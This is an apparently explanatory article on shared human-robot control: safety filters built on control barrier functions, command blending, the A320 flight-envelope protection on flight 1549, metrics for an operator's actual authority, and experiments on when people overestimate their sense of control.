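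If the software has no acceptable command ready, the arm holds still. If the tool is at the boundary and the operator keeps pushing inward, the arm automatically returns to its starting pose and waits until the operator recalibrates and restarts it. Without this reset, the tool would stay at the boundary for as long as the operator pushed. A panel in the headset shows the filter's state, the nearest protected object and whether the filter is correcting the command.

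The researchers tested this with the power off, in six rounds at each of two standing positions. In each round, the operator first tried to work the target switch and then deliberately moved the tool towards the other one. The tool never touched the wrong switch, and 11 of the 12 deliberate approaches ended in an automatic return. The operator worked the target switch in 10 of the 12 rounds. Both failures came after a change of target, and the operator attributed them to the reach of the robot's single tool.

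The real robot was not tested without a filter, but a simulated robot was. The simulated robot pressed a button with one finger, and its filter also controlled which part of the hand could touch the button and how the finger could move. It completed all nine runs safely with this filter and five of nine without one. When the filter let any part of the hand touch the target, as the real robot's filter does, another finger hit the button's guard in three of nine runs.

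How often the filter changed the operator's command depended heavily on where the robot stood. It changed the command in 8% of control cycles at the first position and 27% at the second, where the tool started 12 cm from the other switch's box instead of 28 cm. At the first position, it made no corrections before the tool came closest to the target. In one round at the second position, it made 583 corrections before that point, about 12 seconds' worth. In two rounds at the second position, the arm also returned to its starting pose before that point. An operator who had practised at the first position would have found the arm less responsive at the second, although the filter's rule was the same.

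Of the 158 holds, 148 lasted no more than two cycles, too short to matter, but one lasted 61 seconds. The tool had moved past the edge of the other switch's box, where the filter's geometry calculation stopped working, so the software rejected 3,069 cycles in a row. Nothing changed while the arm was still, and the software had no timeout, so the arm stayed frozen until the operator requested a manual return.

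### US Airways flight 1549

Airliners have long had comparable protections. In the Airbus A320, which US regulators approved in 1988, computers process the pilot's sidestick movements before they reach the control surfaces. The computers limit, among other things, the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air, because a wing stalls and loses lift when this angle is too high. Above a threshold, the stick's position sets the angle directly, and pulling the stick fully back gives the highest angle allowed. Under some conditions, additional features weaken the pilot's input further, so the aircraft can't reach that maximum.

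In January 2009, flight 1549 lost almost all thrust after hitting a flock of geese, and the captain ditched in the Hudson River. According to the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the aircraft was slow enough to activate its angle-of-attack protection from 150 feet above the water. The captain pulled the stick back progressively below 100 feet, and all the way in the last 50, to raise the nose and soften the touchdown. According to an Airbus simulation, the system "attenuated" his inputs and limited the nose-up response, although the angle of attack was still about 3.5° below the maximum.

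The report doesn't conclude that the protection made the landing worse. It notes that the aircraft delivered the maximum performance available for its weight and configuration at that moment, and that the captain could pull fully back without risking a stall. The board's findings, listed in the FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* (2025), partly attribute the difficulty of raising the nose to high angles of attack caused by low airspeed. A summary in the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* states more strongly that the protection "inhibited the flare", the nose-up movement before touchdown.

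The captain had few ways of noticing that the protection was active. A black and amber strip on the airspeed scale marks the speed at which it becomes active, but the NTSB thought pilots could overlook it in an emergency. The stick gives no physical cue of low speed. The aircraft also has a spoken low-speed warning, but ground-proximity alerts take priority over it and probably silenced it. Airbus's training didn't cover the features that weaken stick inputs, and the NTSB recommended adding them. Such training would prepare pilots for a weak response, but it wouldn't help them judge during a landing how much of the weakness came from the computers and how much from flying slowly.

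### When a filter sits on top of a blend

Similarly, when a robot blends commands and then filters them, the operator sees one deviation from their command, and either layer could have caused it.

Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) built such a stack in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* and tested it with ten people in virtual reality. Their software averages the hand position the operator asks for with the one the robot proposes, giving the robot less weight as the two positions move apart. A solver then looks for joint angles that bring the arm close to the blended position while a barrier condition keeps it away from obstacles. The filter has to come after the blend because, as with the water jug, two safe commands can average into an unsafe one.

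With this order, the filter also stays close to the blended command, which may already be far from the operator's. Suppose the gripper is 10 cm from a limit under the rule in the table, and the operator pushes forward at 0.4 m/s. The robot's own command is 0.1 m/s because it is slowing down to grasp the glass. With α at 0.5, the blend is 0.25 m/s, and the filter reduces it to 0.2 m/s. In a log of each layer's changes, the blend would account for three quarters of the reduction. But the final command would be the same without the blend, because the filter alone would cut 0.4 m/s to 0.2 m/s.

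The blend alone could produce the same 0.2 m/s, with α at two thirds and no limit nearby. If the robot has the wrong goal, steering firmly towards the mug should correct its estimate and restore the operator's share of control. Near a limit, pushing harder achieves nothing, and the operator needs to take another route. Pushing harder may even do harm there, because the software that estimates the goal also receives those stick movements and can treat them as evidence about the target.

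A filter can also make the robot stall where blending alone would have caused a collision. In the jug example, a smooth filter would slow the gripper almost to a stop in front of the jug, even though the person and the robot each had a safe way round it. The operator would have no sign that the gripper had slowed because they and the robot were heading for different sides.

Software can distinguish such causes, at least internally. The panel on Liu and colleagues' humanoid has one state for corrections by the obstacle filter and another for corrections by the arm's speed and joint limits.

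### What a filter guarantees

The formal guarantee is that a system starting inside the safe set will stay there, a property called forward invariance. This guarantee depends on several assumptions that a real robot may not meet.

The filter must know what to avoid. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) points out that standard barrier filters implicitly assume full perception of the environment. Liu and colleagues' robot kept the same boxes for all six rounds at a position, so the filter would not have accounted for a cabinet door that opened halfway through. In simulation, they tested outdated maps in two layouts. Neither test led to unsafe contact, but the robot never pressed the button when the panel had rotated by 5°.

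A safety filter can guarantee safety only if the other people and machines behave as its designer assumed. Engineers write such conditions into an operational design domain, a statement of the circumstances in which the system should be safe. Bajcsy and Fisac explain that, for aircraft collision avoidance, it specifies how much thrust and what angle of attack each aircraft can use. Designing for a wider range of behavior protects against more but restricts the operator more. Oh and colleagues chose not to design for the possibility that the other car might try to cause a crash, because their filter would then have prevented overtaking altogether. They accepted that, as a result, they couldn't guarantee that no collisions would occur.

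The robot must also be physically able to carry out the filter's commands. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, distinguishes candidate barrier functions from valid ones and finds that engineers often assume a safe command exists without showing that the motors can deliver it. Suppose the gripper approaches its limit at 0.8 m/s with k at 4 per second. The filter first acts 20 cm from the limit, but with braking of 1 m/s² the gripper needs 32 cm to stop, so it hits the limit, although according to the equation this should be impossible. A valid barrier function rules this out because it certifies that safety is achievable within the actuation limits (*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, 2026).

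Timing also matters because the equations describe continuous motion, while software acts in steps. *Physical AI* warns that continuous-time guarantees don't automatically carry over to sampled or delayed control. Under the rule in the table, a gripper that kept its last speed for more than half a second could pass the limit. Even with frequent updates, the arm lags slightly behind its commands. In Liu and colleagues' trials, the commanded position never came closer than 50 mm to a protected box, but the measured position came within 49.04 mm. Their 5 cm margin easily covered the difference. Guler and colleagues call their guarantee approximate because their solver satisfies the constraints only to within a numerical tolerance.

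If V is learned, the guarantee also depends on the network having learned it correctly. Oh and colleagues acknowledge this. They didn't attempt to verify their learned V, and relied instead on the very low failure rate in their experiment with 83 drivers. That rate is good statistical evidence for this track and these cars, but it doesn't prove that the guarantee holds.

None of these guarantees limits how much of the operator's command the filter may remove. During the 61 seconds that the arm was frozen, it stayed clear of the wrong switch, but the operator's hand movements had no effect on it.

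## How can the operator's actual share be measured?

The arbitration weight, α, describes how software mixes the operator's and robot's commands, but it doesn't measure how much each controls the motion. If α is 0.5, the operator commands a tenth of full speed to the right, and the robot commands full speed forward, the gripper moves about 84° away from the operator's direction because the robot's command is ten times as large. Some controllers, including safety filters and the hindsight method of Javdani and colleagues, have no α.

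Researchers have measured the operator's share by comparing the operator's command with the executed command. Another method is to estimate how much the executed command would have changed if the operator had steered differently. The two methods can give opposite results.

### Comparing what goes in with what comes out

Input modification is the size of the difference between the two commands:

IM = ‖u_h − u‖

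Oh and colleagues used it to quantify drivers' agency, reasoning that agency depends on how much a filter intervenes and not just on whether it does. Collier and colleagues used the disagreement angle, which is the angle between the same two commands:

θ_d = arctan2(|u × u_h|, u · u_h)

The measure was proposed as a proxy for the immediate feeling of control, one component of the sense of agency, because software can compute it while the robot is moving.

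In the (sideways, forward) notation of the mug example, suppose the operator steers straight to the right, u_h = (1, 0), while the robot's command is to go right and forward, u_r = (0.8, 0.6). With α at 0.5, the executed command is (0.9, 0.3). The operator's command minus the executed one is (0.1, −0.3), so the input modification is 0.32, and the disagreement angle is 18.4°. This and the other worked examples in this section are original arithmetic, not published findings.

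In a linear blend, the input modification equals the robot's weight, α, times the distance between the robot's command and the operator's. A modification of 0.09 could therefore come from a robot with a weight of 0.9 whose command is 0.1 away from the operator's, or from one with a weight of 0.1 whose command is 0.9 away.

The angle between the operator's command and the executed command doesn't measure speed. It suited Collier and colleagues' arm, which blended only direction, but if a filter slows a gripper from 0.4 m/s to 0.04 m/s without turning it, the angle stays at zero. If the filter stops the arm completely, the executed command has no direction. Most programming languages return zero for arctan2(0, 0), so a log of the angle would show perfect agreement even though the arm had stopped.

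Input modification registers both cases, but its value depends on the units. Oh and colleagues' measure combines normalised steering, throttle and brake commands, so a change of 0.3 in steering counts the same as a change of 0.3 in braking. In *SAPS*, a full-scale rotation command meant 0.5 radians per step in simulation and 0.15 on the real arm, while a full-scale translation command meant 5 cm in both. The same physical correction to a rotation would therefore produce an input modification more than three times as large on the real arm as in simulation.

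### The blind spot

Now suppose that both commands are (1, 0) and α is 0.9. The executed command is also (1, 0), so the input modification and the disagreement angle are both zero, just as they would be in pure teleoperation. Then the operator turns the stick by 30° while the robot holds its course. The executed command becomes about (0.99, 0.05), so the motion turns by only 2.9°. The input modification rises to 0.47 and the disagreement angle to 27.1°. The operator had little authority all along but had no evidence of this until they tried to change direction.

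The formula for actual authority is a sensitivity, with Δ standing for a change in a command:

S = ‖Δu‖ / ‖Δu_h‖

If α and the robot command stay fixed, S is 1 − α. That is 0.1 here and 0.5 in the first example, where turning the stick by 30° would turn the motion by 15°. Software could estimate S by running a second copy of the controller on a slightly different stick position and comparing the two outputs, without sending the second to the motors. If the controller adds random noise, both copies would need the same noise, or the estimate would partly reflect chance.

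Using S to measure an operator's authority is also an argument made here, not an established result, but it has published relatives. Izadi, Bhardwaj and Ghasemi (2020), in *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm*, model a steering wheel that a driver and a motor turn together. Leaving out road forces and the wheel's own inertia and damping, its angle is

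θ = (Z_H θ_H + Z_A θ_A) / (Z_H + Z_A)

where θ_H and θ_A are the angles that the driver and the automation intend, and Z_H and Z_A are their impedances, roughly how stiffly each holds the wheel. The wheel's sensitivity to the driver's intention is therefore Z_H / (Z_H + Z_A). If both are equally stiff, it is 0.5, and a driver who tenses their arm to three times that stiffness raises it to 0.75. With a blended joystick, gripping harder achieves nothing.

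A high S doesn't mean that the operator gets the motion they want, since a controller that reversed every stick movement would score 1. S can also depend on the stick's position. With Trautman's method, for instance, S is close to zero except around the stick position at which the robot changes route.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure something different, the influence a person actually exerts over many decisions:

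Resp(Z) = H(Z | automation) / H(Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula gives the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome Z that remains for someone who knows everything the automation did. Suppose a robot proposes the mug half the time and the glass half the time, and the operator has the final say. If the operator overrules one in ten proposals of each kind, the score is 0.47. If they never overrule a proposal, the score is 0, even though they could have overruled every one. Sensitivity would count that unused power as authority. Douer and Meyer found that the human's score is often low even in systems that assign major functions to the human. Their model assumes that the statistics stay constant over time, which is doubtful for an operator who is still learning the system.

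### Authority behind a safety filter

Behind a filter, the operator's authority can be complete in one direction and absent in another. Paudel, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots*, give a formula that makes this easy to see. Their filter corrects the velocity commands of a drone's planning software, but the same calculation works for a joystick. A command passes unchanged if it satisfies g · u_h ≥ b, where g points away from the obstacle and b sets how fast the drone may approach. Otherwise, the filter executes

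u = u_h + ((b − g · u_h) / ‖g‖²) g

The correction points along g, so it cancels any further push towards the obstacle and leaves the rest of the command alone.

Suppose this filter limits a gripper's forward speed to 0.2 m/s, and the operator asks for 0.1 m/s sideways and 0.4 m/s forward. The filter leaves the sideways command unchanged and reduces the forward command to 0.2 m/s. Raising the forward request to 0.5 m/s or lowering it to 0.3 m/s changes nothing, so S is 0 in that direction. The operator regains forward control only by asking for less than 0.2 m/s. Raising the sideways request from 0.1 to 0.2 m/s has its full effect, so S is 1 in that direction. While the filter is inactive, S is 1 in every direction.

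A second constraint keeps the drone out of unmapped space. When both constraints are active and block different directions, they fix the drone's horizontal velocity completely, so small changes to the command have no effect.

Input modification is therefore a much better guide to the operator's authority with a smooth filter than with a blend. If it is zero, the filter is inactive and the operator has full authority, at least over small changes, unless the command is exactly at the limit. With a last-resort filter, input modification can also be zero during a complete takeover, if the driver happens to brake exactly as the filter would.

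### How often and how much

To compare whole drives or tasks, researchers must summarise thousands of commands, and the choice of summary can reverse the ranking. Suppose filter A changes 30 commands in every 100 by 0.1 each, and filter B changes 10 by 0.5 each. B intervenes less often, but its average modification over all 100 commands is 0.05, against 0.03 for A. Similarly, Oh and colleagues found that their smooth filter intervened more often than their last-resort filter but made smaller changes. They therefore averaged the input modification over the whole drive, including moments without intervention.

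The same problem arises when researchers count how often the human intervenes. *SAPS* reports the percentage of time "under human control", meaning the time the operator spent moving the stick. In simulation, this was 46.5% with an equal blend and 32.2% with a takeover rule that gave the operator all the weight whenever they steered. The blend scored higher on this measure, but it gave operators only half the weight while they steered, so their average weight over the whole task was about 0.23, against 0.32 with takeover. On the real arm, the percentages were almost the same, 45.4% and 44.3%, but the average weights were 0.23 and 0.44.

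### When the stick also moves the robot's command

So far, the robot command and α have stayed fixed while the stick moved. In most blending controllers, they don't. For a small stick movement, the full change is approximately

Δu = (1 − α)Δu_h + αΔu_r + (u_r − u_h)Δα

The first term is the stick's direct effect. The second is its effect on the robot command, for instance when the stick input leads the software to infer a different goal. The third is its effect on the weight.

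The agreement rule in *SAPS* shows how much the third term can matter. If both commands start at (1, 0), turning the stick by 30° turns the motion by less than a fifth of a degree, because the robot keeps over 99% of the weight. A 90° turn of the stick turns the motion by 45°, and a 120° turn by about 117°. Between 90° and 120°, the motion turns more than twice as far as the stick. The operator would therefore appear to have almost no authority in a test with small stick movements and nearly all of it in a test with large ones, so any figure for S needs to include the size of the movement.

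The measure also needs a time span, because goal inference is delayed. At the third reading in the earlier table of the mug and the glass, S was zero under the aggressive rule, although the operator had full control one reading later. In *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, Aronson and Short (2024) study this by treating the assistance itself as the system the user controls. In their analysis, as in that example, changing the robot's goal takes more effort the more input the user has already given for the old one. They also show that there are some robot actions the user cannot produce with any stick input. An operator can therefore have little authority over the robot's motion in the next tenth of a second and a great deal over where the gripper ends up, or the reverse.

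### When operators adapt

People steer differently when a robot is helping, so the operator commands in a log don't show what the person would have done alone. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani and colleagues describe a user who let the robot do most of the work and only corrected its choice of object. The assistance always moved the arm forward, so this user never steered forward in three trials. Other users liked the method less and often steered against it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) compared four levels of assistance, from direct control to full autonomy, and total joystick input fell with each increase in assistance.

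People can also learn to cancel out unwanted help. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024), participants steered a robot to pick up a cup while the "assistance" drove it away from the goal. They still reached the cup, which required correcting for the robot's changed response.

Adaptation like this makes the first two measures hard to interpret. The table below uses the controller from the first example, with u_r at (0.8, 0.6) and α at 0.5. Only the operator's strategy changes, and we assume the stick has enough travel for all three strategies.

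| Operator's strategy | u_h | u | Input modification | Angle | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the robot's lead | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0° | 0.5 |
| Steers right, ignoring the robot | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.32 | 18.4° | 0.5 |
| Steers against the robot in order to go right | (1.2, −0.6) | (1, 0) | 0.63 | 26.6° | 0.5 |

The third operator has the worst scores on both measures despite getting exactly the motion they want, while the first has perfect scores but may have given up on going right. A log isn't enough to distinguish these cases, since a recorded command of (1.2, −0.6) could come from someone who wants to go that way or from someone compensating to go straight to the right. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that different explanations fit the same data equally well.

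Measuring force doesn't necessarily reveal the operator's share of control. In *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*, Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015) used the torque between a driver's hands and the steering wheel to work out who was leading. When the system was leading, they found it difficult to tell whether the driver was following its guidance or resisting it, because that requires knowing the torque produced by the driver's muscles.

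Researchers can narrow down what participants intend by telling them where to go. Izadi and colleagues planned to do this in their driving experiments, using a set path to represent the driver's intention. Knowing the target still doesn't reveal how someone would have steered without help, and their behaviour in unassisted trials is an imperfect substitute. What the robot displays can also affect the input. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024), participants gave less input when a screen showed the robot's belief about their goal.

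Sensitivity avoids part of this problem because estimating it doesn't require knowing what the operator wanted. It is the same in all three rows of the table only because α is fixed. Under the agreement rule in *SAPS*, an operator who has learned to exaggerate their turns has more authority than one who steers gently, even though both use the same controller.

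## When do people think they control more than they do?

People are most likely to overestimate their control when the motion matches what they want and nothing shows them what their own command would have done. In one experiment, students felt more in control of a moving dot when a computer was ignoring half of their key presses than when it carried out all of them. In another, people who had a tenth of the control over a cursor rated their control about as highly as when they had all of it.

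### Where the feeling of control comes from

The comparator model ties the feeling of control to prediction. When a person moves, the brain uses a copy of the command to the muscles to predict what they will see and feel. The more closely the feedback matches the prediction, the more strongly the person feels that they caused the event. Sato and Yasuda (2005), in *Illusion of sense of self-agency*, found that people felt less like the source of a tone when they couldn't predict its timing and pitch. People tolerate some mismatch, though. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, describe an experiment in which people attributed a cursor's movements to someone else once the cursor deviated from their joystick movements by more than 50°.

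Like input modification, this comparison doesn't detect a loss of authority that causes no conflict with the robot. If the model is right, people will notice conflicts but miss this kind of loss.

Other theories treat the feeling of control as a conclusion people draw from the result. In the psychologist Daniel Wegner's account, people feel that they caused an event if it matches what they intended beforehand and no other cause seems likelier. In one of his experiments, participants watched themselves in a mirror while someone behind them reached forward and made arm movements. Participants who heard each movement announced in advance reported some control over the other person's arms.

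People may also infer that they were in control because they reached their goal. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) call this goal-directed inference in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*. They cite a computer game in which players felt more in control when they scored well, even when the game had helped them by counting near misses as hits.

James Moore and Paul Fletcher's cue integration theory combines these accounts. It holds that people draw on several cues, including their success and how the gripper's motion compares with the stick's, and give more weight to the more reliable ones. In the standard calculation, a cue's weight is inversely proportional to its variance. Suppose a person would estimate their share of control at 0.5 from the comparison alone, with a standard error of 0.1, and at 0.9 from their success alone, with a standard error of 0.3. The combined estimate is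 0.54. If a lag raises the comparison's standard error to 0.6, the combined estimate rises to 0.82, even though the two separate estimates haven't changed.

The theory fits many results, partly because researchers seldom measure how reliable each cue is for their participants. Without that measurement, they can usually explain a result afterwards by choosing cue weights that fit it.

### Ratings and time estimates

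Most experiments on this subject ask people to rate how much control they felt. These explicit ratings are considered judgements, which can depend on what people know about the machine and how they understand the question. Psychologists also use implicit measures, in which they don't ask about control. The most common is intentional binding, the tendency for a deliberate action and its effect to seem closer together in time than they were.

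*I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues) describes two ways to measure people's sense of controlling their own actions. In one, a person watches a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds, presses a button that produces a beep, and reports where the hand was at the press or at the beep. The researchers compare these reports with reports from trials in which the press or the beep occurs alone. When the beep came 250 ms after the press, 18 people placed the press 7 ms too late and the beep 36 ms too early on average, so the interval seemed 43 ms shorter. When an outside force moves the finger, the interval tends to seem longer than it was.

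In the other method, people estimate the interval directly. Coyle and colleagues used it to study a mouse pointer that drifted towards the nearest target. In each trial, each of the 24 participants chose one of two targets, clicked on it, heard a beep 150, 400 or 700 ms later, and estimated the delay. They underestimated it by an average of 16.8 ms without assistance and 16.3 ms with mild assistance. They overestimated it by 9.9 ms with medium assistance and 4.5 ms with strong assistance. The step from mild to medium was the only significant one. Participants' comments suggest that they noticed even the mild assistance, so by this measure they kept their sense of agency at that level while knowing they were being helped.

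Individual estimates varied far more than these averages, with standard deviations of 71 to 86 ms. The measure also covers only the time between the click and the beep, after the pointer had reached the target, so it may reflect the feeling of causing the beep more than that of steering the pointer.

Success also affects binding. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment in which people aimed at targets with a joystick while the computer took over varying amounts of control. More automation weakened binding when people missed the target, but not when they hit it. In another experiment, people who worked with a computer partner showed no binding even when they knew their own key press had caused the tone. Explicit and implicit measures can therefore disagree, and Bergström (2022) notes that it is unclear whether they "relate to control in the same sense".

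### When a computer ignores wrong commands

The dot experiment by Wen and colleagues is probably the closest laboratory model of a filter that silently removes commands. Seventeen students steered a dot that moved across a screen at constant speed. Each press of the left or right arrow key changed the dot's direction by 10° after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 ms. The students had to get the dot into a square in one corner as quickly as possible.

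In half of the 60 trials, the computer carried out every press. In the other half, whenever the dot was heading within 90° of the square's direction, the computer ignored any press that would turn the dot away. The researchers didn't mention this assistance, though they did warn participants that the dot would sometimes respond late or be out of their control. After each trial, participants rated how much they had controlled the dot, from 1 to 9.

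| Delay | Presses ignored in assisted trials | Time to reach the square with assistance | Control rating with assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | shorter | higher |
| 700 ms | 50.4% | shorter | higher |

Only one participant noticed that many key presses had no effect while the dot was heading straight for the square. Neither key worked then, because a turn in either direction would have taken the dot off course. At other times in the assisted region, one key had its full effect and the other had none, much like a control stick near a safety limit.

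The delay probably explains why people felt more in control when the computer ignored some of their commands. Someone who presses a key and sees no response is likely to press again, and the dot then turns too far. By ignoring the surplus presses, the computer reduced the person's authority over the dot but kept it closer to the course they wanted.

Success cannot explain the result at 100 ms, where people lost almost a third of their presses and were no faster, but still rated their control about the same. Success also did not fully make up for a delay. People did at least as well with assistance at 400 ms as without it at 100 ms, but they rated their control lower.

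Wen and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which assistance affected the ratings only through performance. The model is consistent with their explanation, but they didn't vary performance independently of assistance, so it can't establish that better performance caused the higher ratings.

A safety filter would produce the same illusion only if its corrections helped the operator succeed. The filter that Liu and colleagues built to keep an imprecise hand movement from touching the wrong switch might do so. A filter that slows the gripper near the table makes the task take longer, so an operator who judges their control by their success should feel less in control.

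### Looking for the missing commands

The result can reverse depending on what people are looking for. In *The influence of performance on action-effect integration in sense of agency*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama repeated the dot task with seven delays from 0 to 480 ms. This time they told participants that the dot might fail to respond to some presses, and asked them to give lower control ratings whenever they noticed this. The computer again ignored about 32% of presses in the assisted trials.

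The 16 participants included in the analysis gave lower ratings with assistance at delays of 0, 80, 160 and 320 ms, and their ratings did not differ significantly at 240, 400 and 480 ms. Assistance no longer raised ratings even at the longest delays. More than half of the participants noticed that some presses had no effect.

The instruction may have changed how people used the rating scale as well as what they felt. In the first experiment, a high rating could mean "the dot went where I wanted", while here the researchers had tied the scale to whether each press worked. But the instruction also seems to have made people more aware of the missing presses, since over half noticed them, compared with one in 17 before.

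Success still affected what people noticed. They were less likely to report a 480 ms delay when the computer was helping them. Another group steered without a target, and their ratings fell at every delay when the computer ignored 32% of presses at random. These participants had no goal, so they could not infer control from success, and they were also deliberately checking whether the keys worked.

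Just knowing that assistance exists may make less difference. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) reports that Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017) found that assistance still raised the sense of agency when they told participants about it. People who know that a computer sometimes helps may not know which movements it has changed, so they can still take credit for the improvement.

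### How little control is enough

Ueda and colleagues varied the computer's share of control in steps. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably from side to side and changed in width. The computer reduced the distance between the cursor and the centre by a set percentage. This amounts to a linear blend where the computer's command is always the correct position. At 90% automation, α is 0.9 and a stick movement has a tenth of its normal effect.

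In some trials the computer increased the error instead, which made the cursor more sensitive to the stick than in manual control. The researchers didn't tell participants about these changes. Two groups of 30 people each completed 36 trials and rated their control from 1 to 7. In the table, the sensitivity S is derived from how the computer changed the error, and the last column compares each rating with the same group's manual-control rating.

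| Automation | Group | S | Control rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| −66% (hindering) | 1 | 1.66 | lower |
| −33% (hindering) | 1 | 1.33 | no significant difference |
| 33% | 1 | 0.67 | higher |
| 66% | 1 | 0.34 | no significant difference |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | 2 | 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 | no significant difference |
| 95% | 2 | 0.05 | lower |
| 100% | 1 and 2 | 0 | lower |

People's ratings of their control didn't follow their actual authority. When the computer hindered them most, they had more influence over the cursor than in manual control, but rated their control lower. Those ratings did not differ significantly from their ratings under full automation, when the stick did nothing.

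People's ratings of their own performance kept rising up to full automation, but their control ratings fell beyond 90% automation, so feeling in control did not simply follow success. Ueda and colleagues explain this through cue integration. In their account, people at low levels of automation couldn't easily tell how far the cursor differed from where they had steered it, but at 95% their own steering had drifted so far from the target that the difference was obvious. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure participants' predictions directly. They approximated these with the position of the uncorrected cursor, which participants never saw.

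The design also hid two clues about who was in control. For the first five seconds of each 16.6-second trial, people steered without seeing the cursor, so that they wouldn't notice its unnatural first movement, which under full automation would have started before their own. The cursor also disappeared if they stopped moving the stick for more than a second, so they couldn't try perhaps the simplest test, which is to let go and see whether the cursor keeps moving.

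The turning point between 90% and 95% was found for this task, so it isn't a guide to how much control an operator needs. Ueda and colleagues suggest that it could be higher for a machine such as a tanker, whose slow response makes the effect of a command hard to predict. The lack of a significant difference at 90% also doesn't prove that people felt just as much control as they did alone.

A similar correction works on people's own hand movements. In *Modified sensory feedback enhances the sense of agency during continuous body movements* (Aoyagi, Wen and colleagues, 2021), people moved a virtual object by hand while a display delay or a 1 kg wrist weight made this harder. Showing the object halfway between the hand's position and the desired position, in effect an equal blend of the two, increased their sense of agency.

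### When both controllers have the same goal

People can judge their share quite well when they can compare their own movement with the result. In *Virtual Co-Embodiment*, Fribourg, Ogawa and colleagues (2020) had 12 pairs of men use virtual reality, with both members of a pair seeing the same virtual body as their own. Its right hand moved to a weighted average of the positions of their two real hands. One person's weight varied between trials from 0 to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, and the other person had the rest. The participants knew that they were sharing control.

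In each trial, the two participants had to touch one of four spheres. Sometimes each person chose a sphere without telling the other, sometimes the display marked the sphere for both, and sometimes it also marked a path to follow. Afterwards, both rated how much they had felt in control, from 1 to 7. In all three tasks, ratings rose steadily with the person's actual weight, by about 0.4 to 0.5 points for each extra 10%.

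The errors appeared mainly when the two people had the same goal. Fribourg and colleagues fitted lines to the ratings, which predict that a person with no control would give a rating of 1.8 when each person chose freely, 2.5 when both followed a marked path, and 2.9, nearly a third of the way up the scale, when both aimed for the same marked sphere. After some well-executed movements, one participant said, "I wondered if it was actually me who had moved the arm".

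With a shared goal, people made similar reaching movements however much control they had, so the virtual hand stayed closer to their own. When they chose freely which sphere to reach for, the virtual hand could head for a different one, which showed that someone else was moving it. The greater the average distance between the real and virtual hands, the lower the ratings, with correlations of about −0.84 in every task.

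These participants could feel where their own hand was, so they directly sensed their uncorrected input. Their partner was another person rather than a computer that always had the right position, so having less control didn't bring the steady improvement it brought in the cursor task. Both differences make a loss of control easier to detect, which may be why ratings followed the actual weight here but not in the experiment by Ueda and colleagues.

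### Help at the moment of reaction

Timing matters most when the task is to react. In *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, Davis, Abbott and Stuart (2025) tested an automatic reflex for an artificial hand. Twenty people without limb loss wore a harness and controlled a virtual gripper by moving their left shoulder, while a cable transmitted the gripping force back to them. When an object began to slip, they had to close the gripper as quickly as possible. In seven of eight conditions, the reflex also closed it by 8 mm, starting between 0 and 600 ms after the slip began.

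Participants felt less agency with assistance than without it in every condition, but the loss was smallest when the assistance began after 400 or 500 ms. Their median reaction time was 380 ms. When the assistance coincided with their own reaction, a few participants didn't detect it and gave high agency ratings. They may have taken the robot's movement for their own.

Most participants noticed the help, probably because they could feel it through the cable. Davis and colleagues suggest that people who experience the robot as a partner moving in time with them can keep much of their sense of agency without mistaking the robot's action for their own. Unlike in the dot task, better performance didn't raise the sense of agency above the unassisted level. Davis and colleagues attribute this to the direct connection between shoulder and gripper, which already gave people a clear sense of control.

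Participants also believed that assistance that began after 600 ms had improved their performance, although it didn't measurably reduce how far the object slipped. The few who didn't notice the well-timed assistance may have credited themselves with the robot's work.

A well-timed signal can raise people's sense of agency without changing the result. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, had participants press a key to stop a moving circle near a goal. They told participants that the circle would sometimes stop regardless of the key press, and it did so in 86% of trials. Participants felt more responsible for stopping the circle when it briefly flashed white as they pressed, although the flash had nothing to do with stopping it.

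### From screens to robots

Similar processes probably shape the feeling of controlling a robot. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* suggests that this feeling depends on whether the robot acts as the person predicted and whether the task goes as they expected. But the conditions that led people to misjudge their control on a screen occur only some of the time with a robot arm.

The biggest difference is that the computers in the dot and cursor tasks knew the goal, while a blending controller has to guess it. While the guess is right, the robot's movements match the operator's intention and lead to success, so the operator may well overestimate their control. If the robot heads for the glass when the operator wants the mug, its movements stop matching the intention and stop leading to success at the same time. Operators are therefore most likely to overestimate their control while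 doing so causes no immediate harm, and they may discover their lack of authority only when they need to correct the robot.

In the first dot experiment, assistance raised ratings with a 400 ms delay but not with a 100 ms delay, so the effect seems more likely with a robot on a slow remote connection than with a responsive wheelchair-mounted arm. A joystick-controlled arm's movement also takes some effort to predict, since a small stick movement can move several joints. That could make the operator's comparison less reliable even without a delay.

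Whether operators can perceive their uncorrected input depends on the controls. Someone using a joystick feels where the stick is but, much like the people in the cursor task, can't see where the gripper would have gone without the robot's correction. Unlike them, a joystick user can usually let go and watch what the arm does. On a steering wheel or a cable-driven hand, the robot's contribution comes back as a force, and the prosthesis results suggest most people would notice it.

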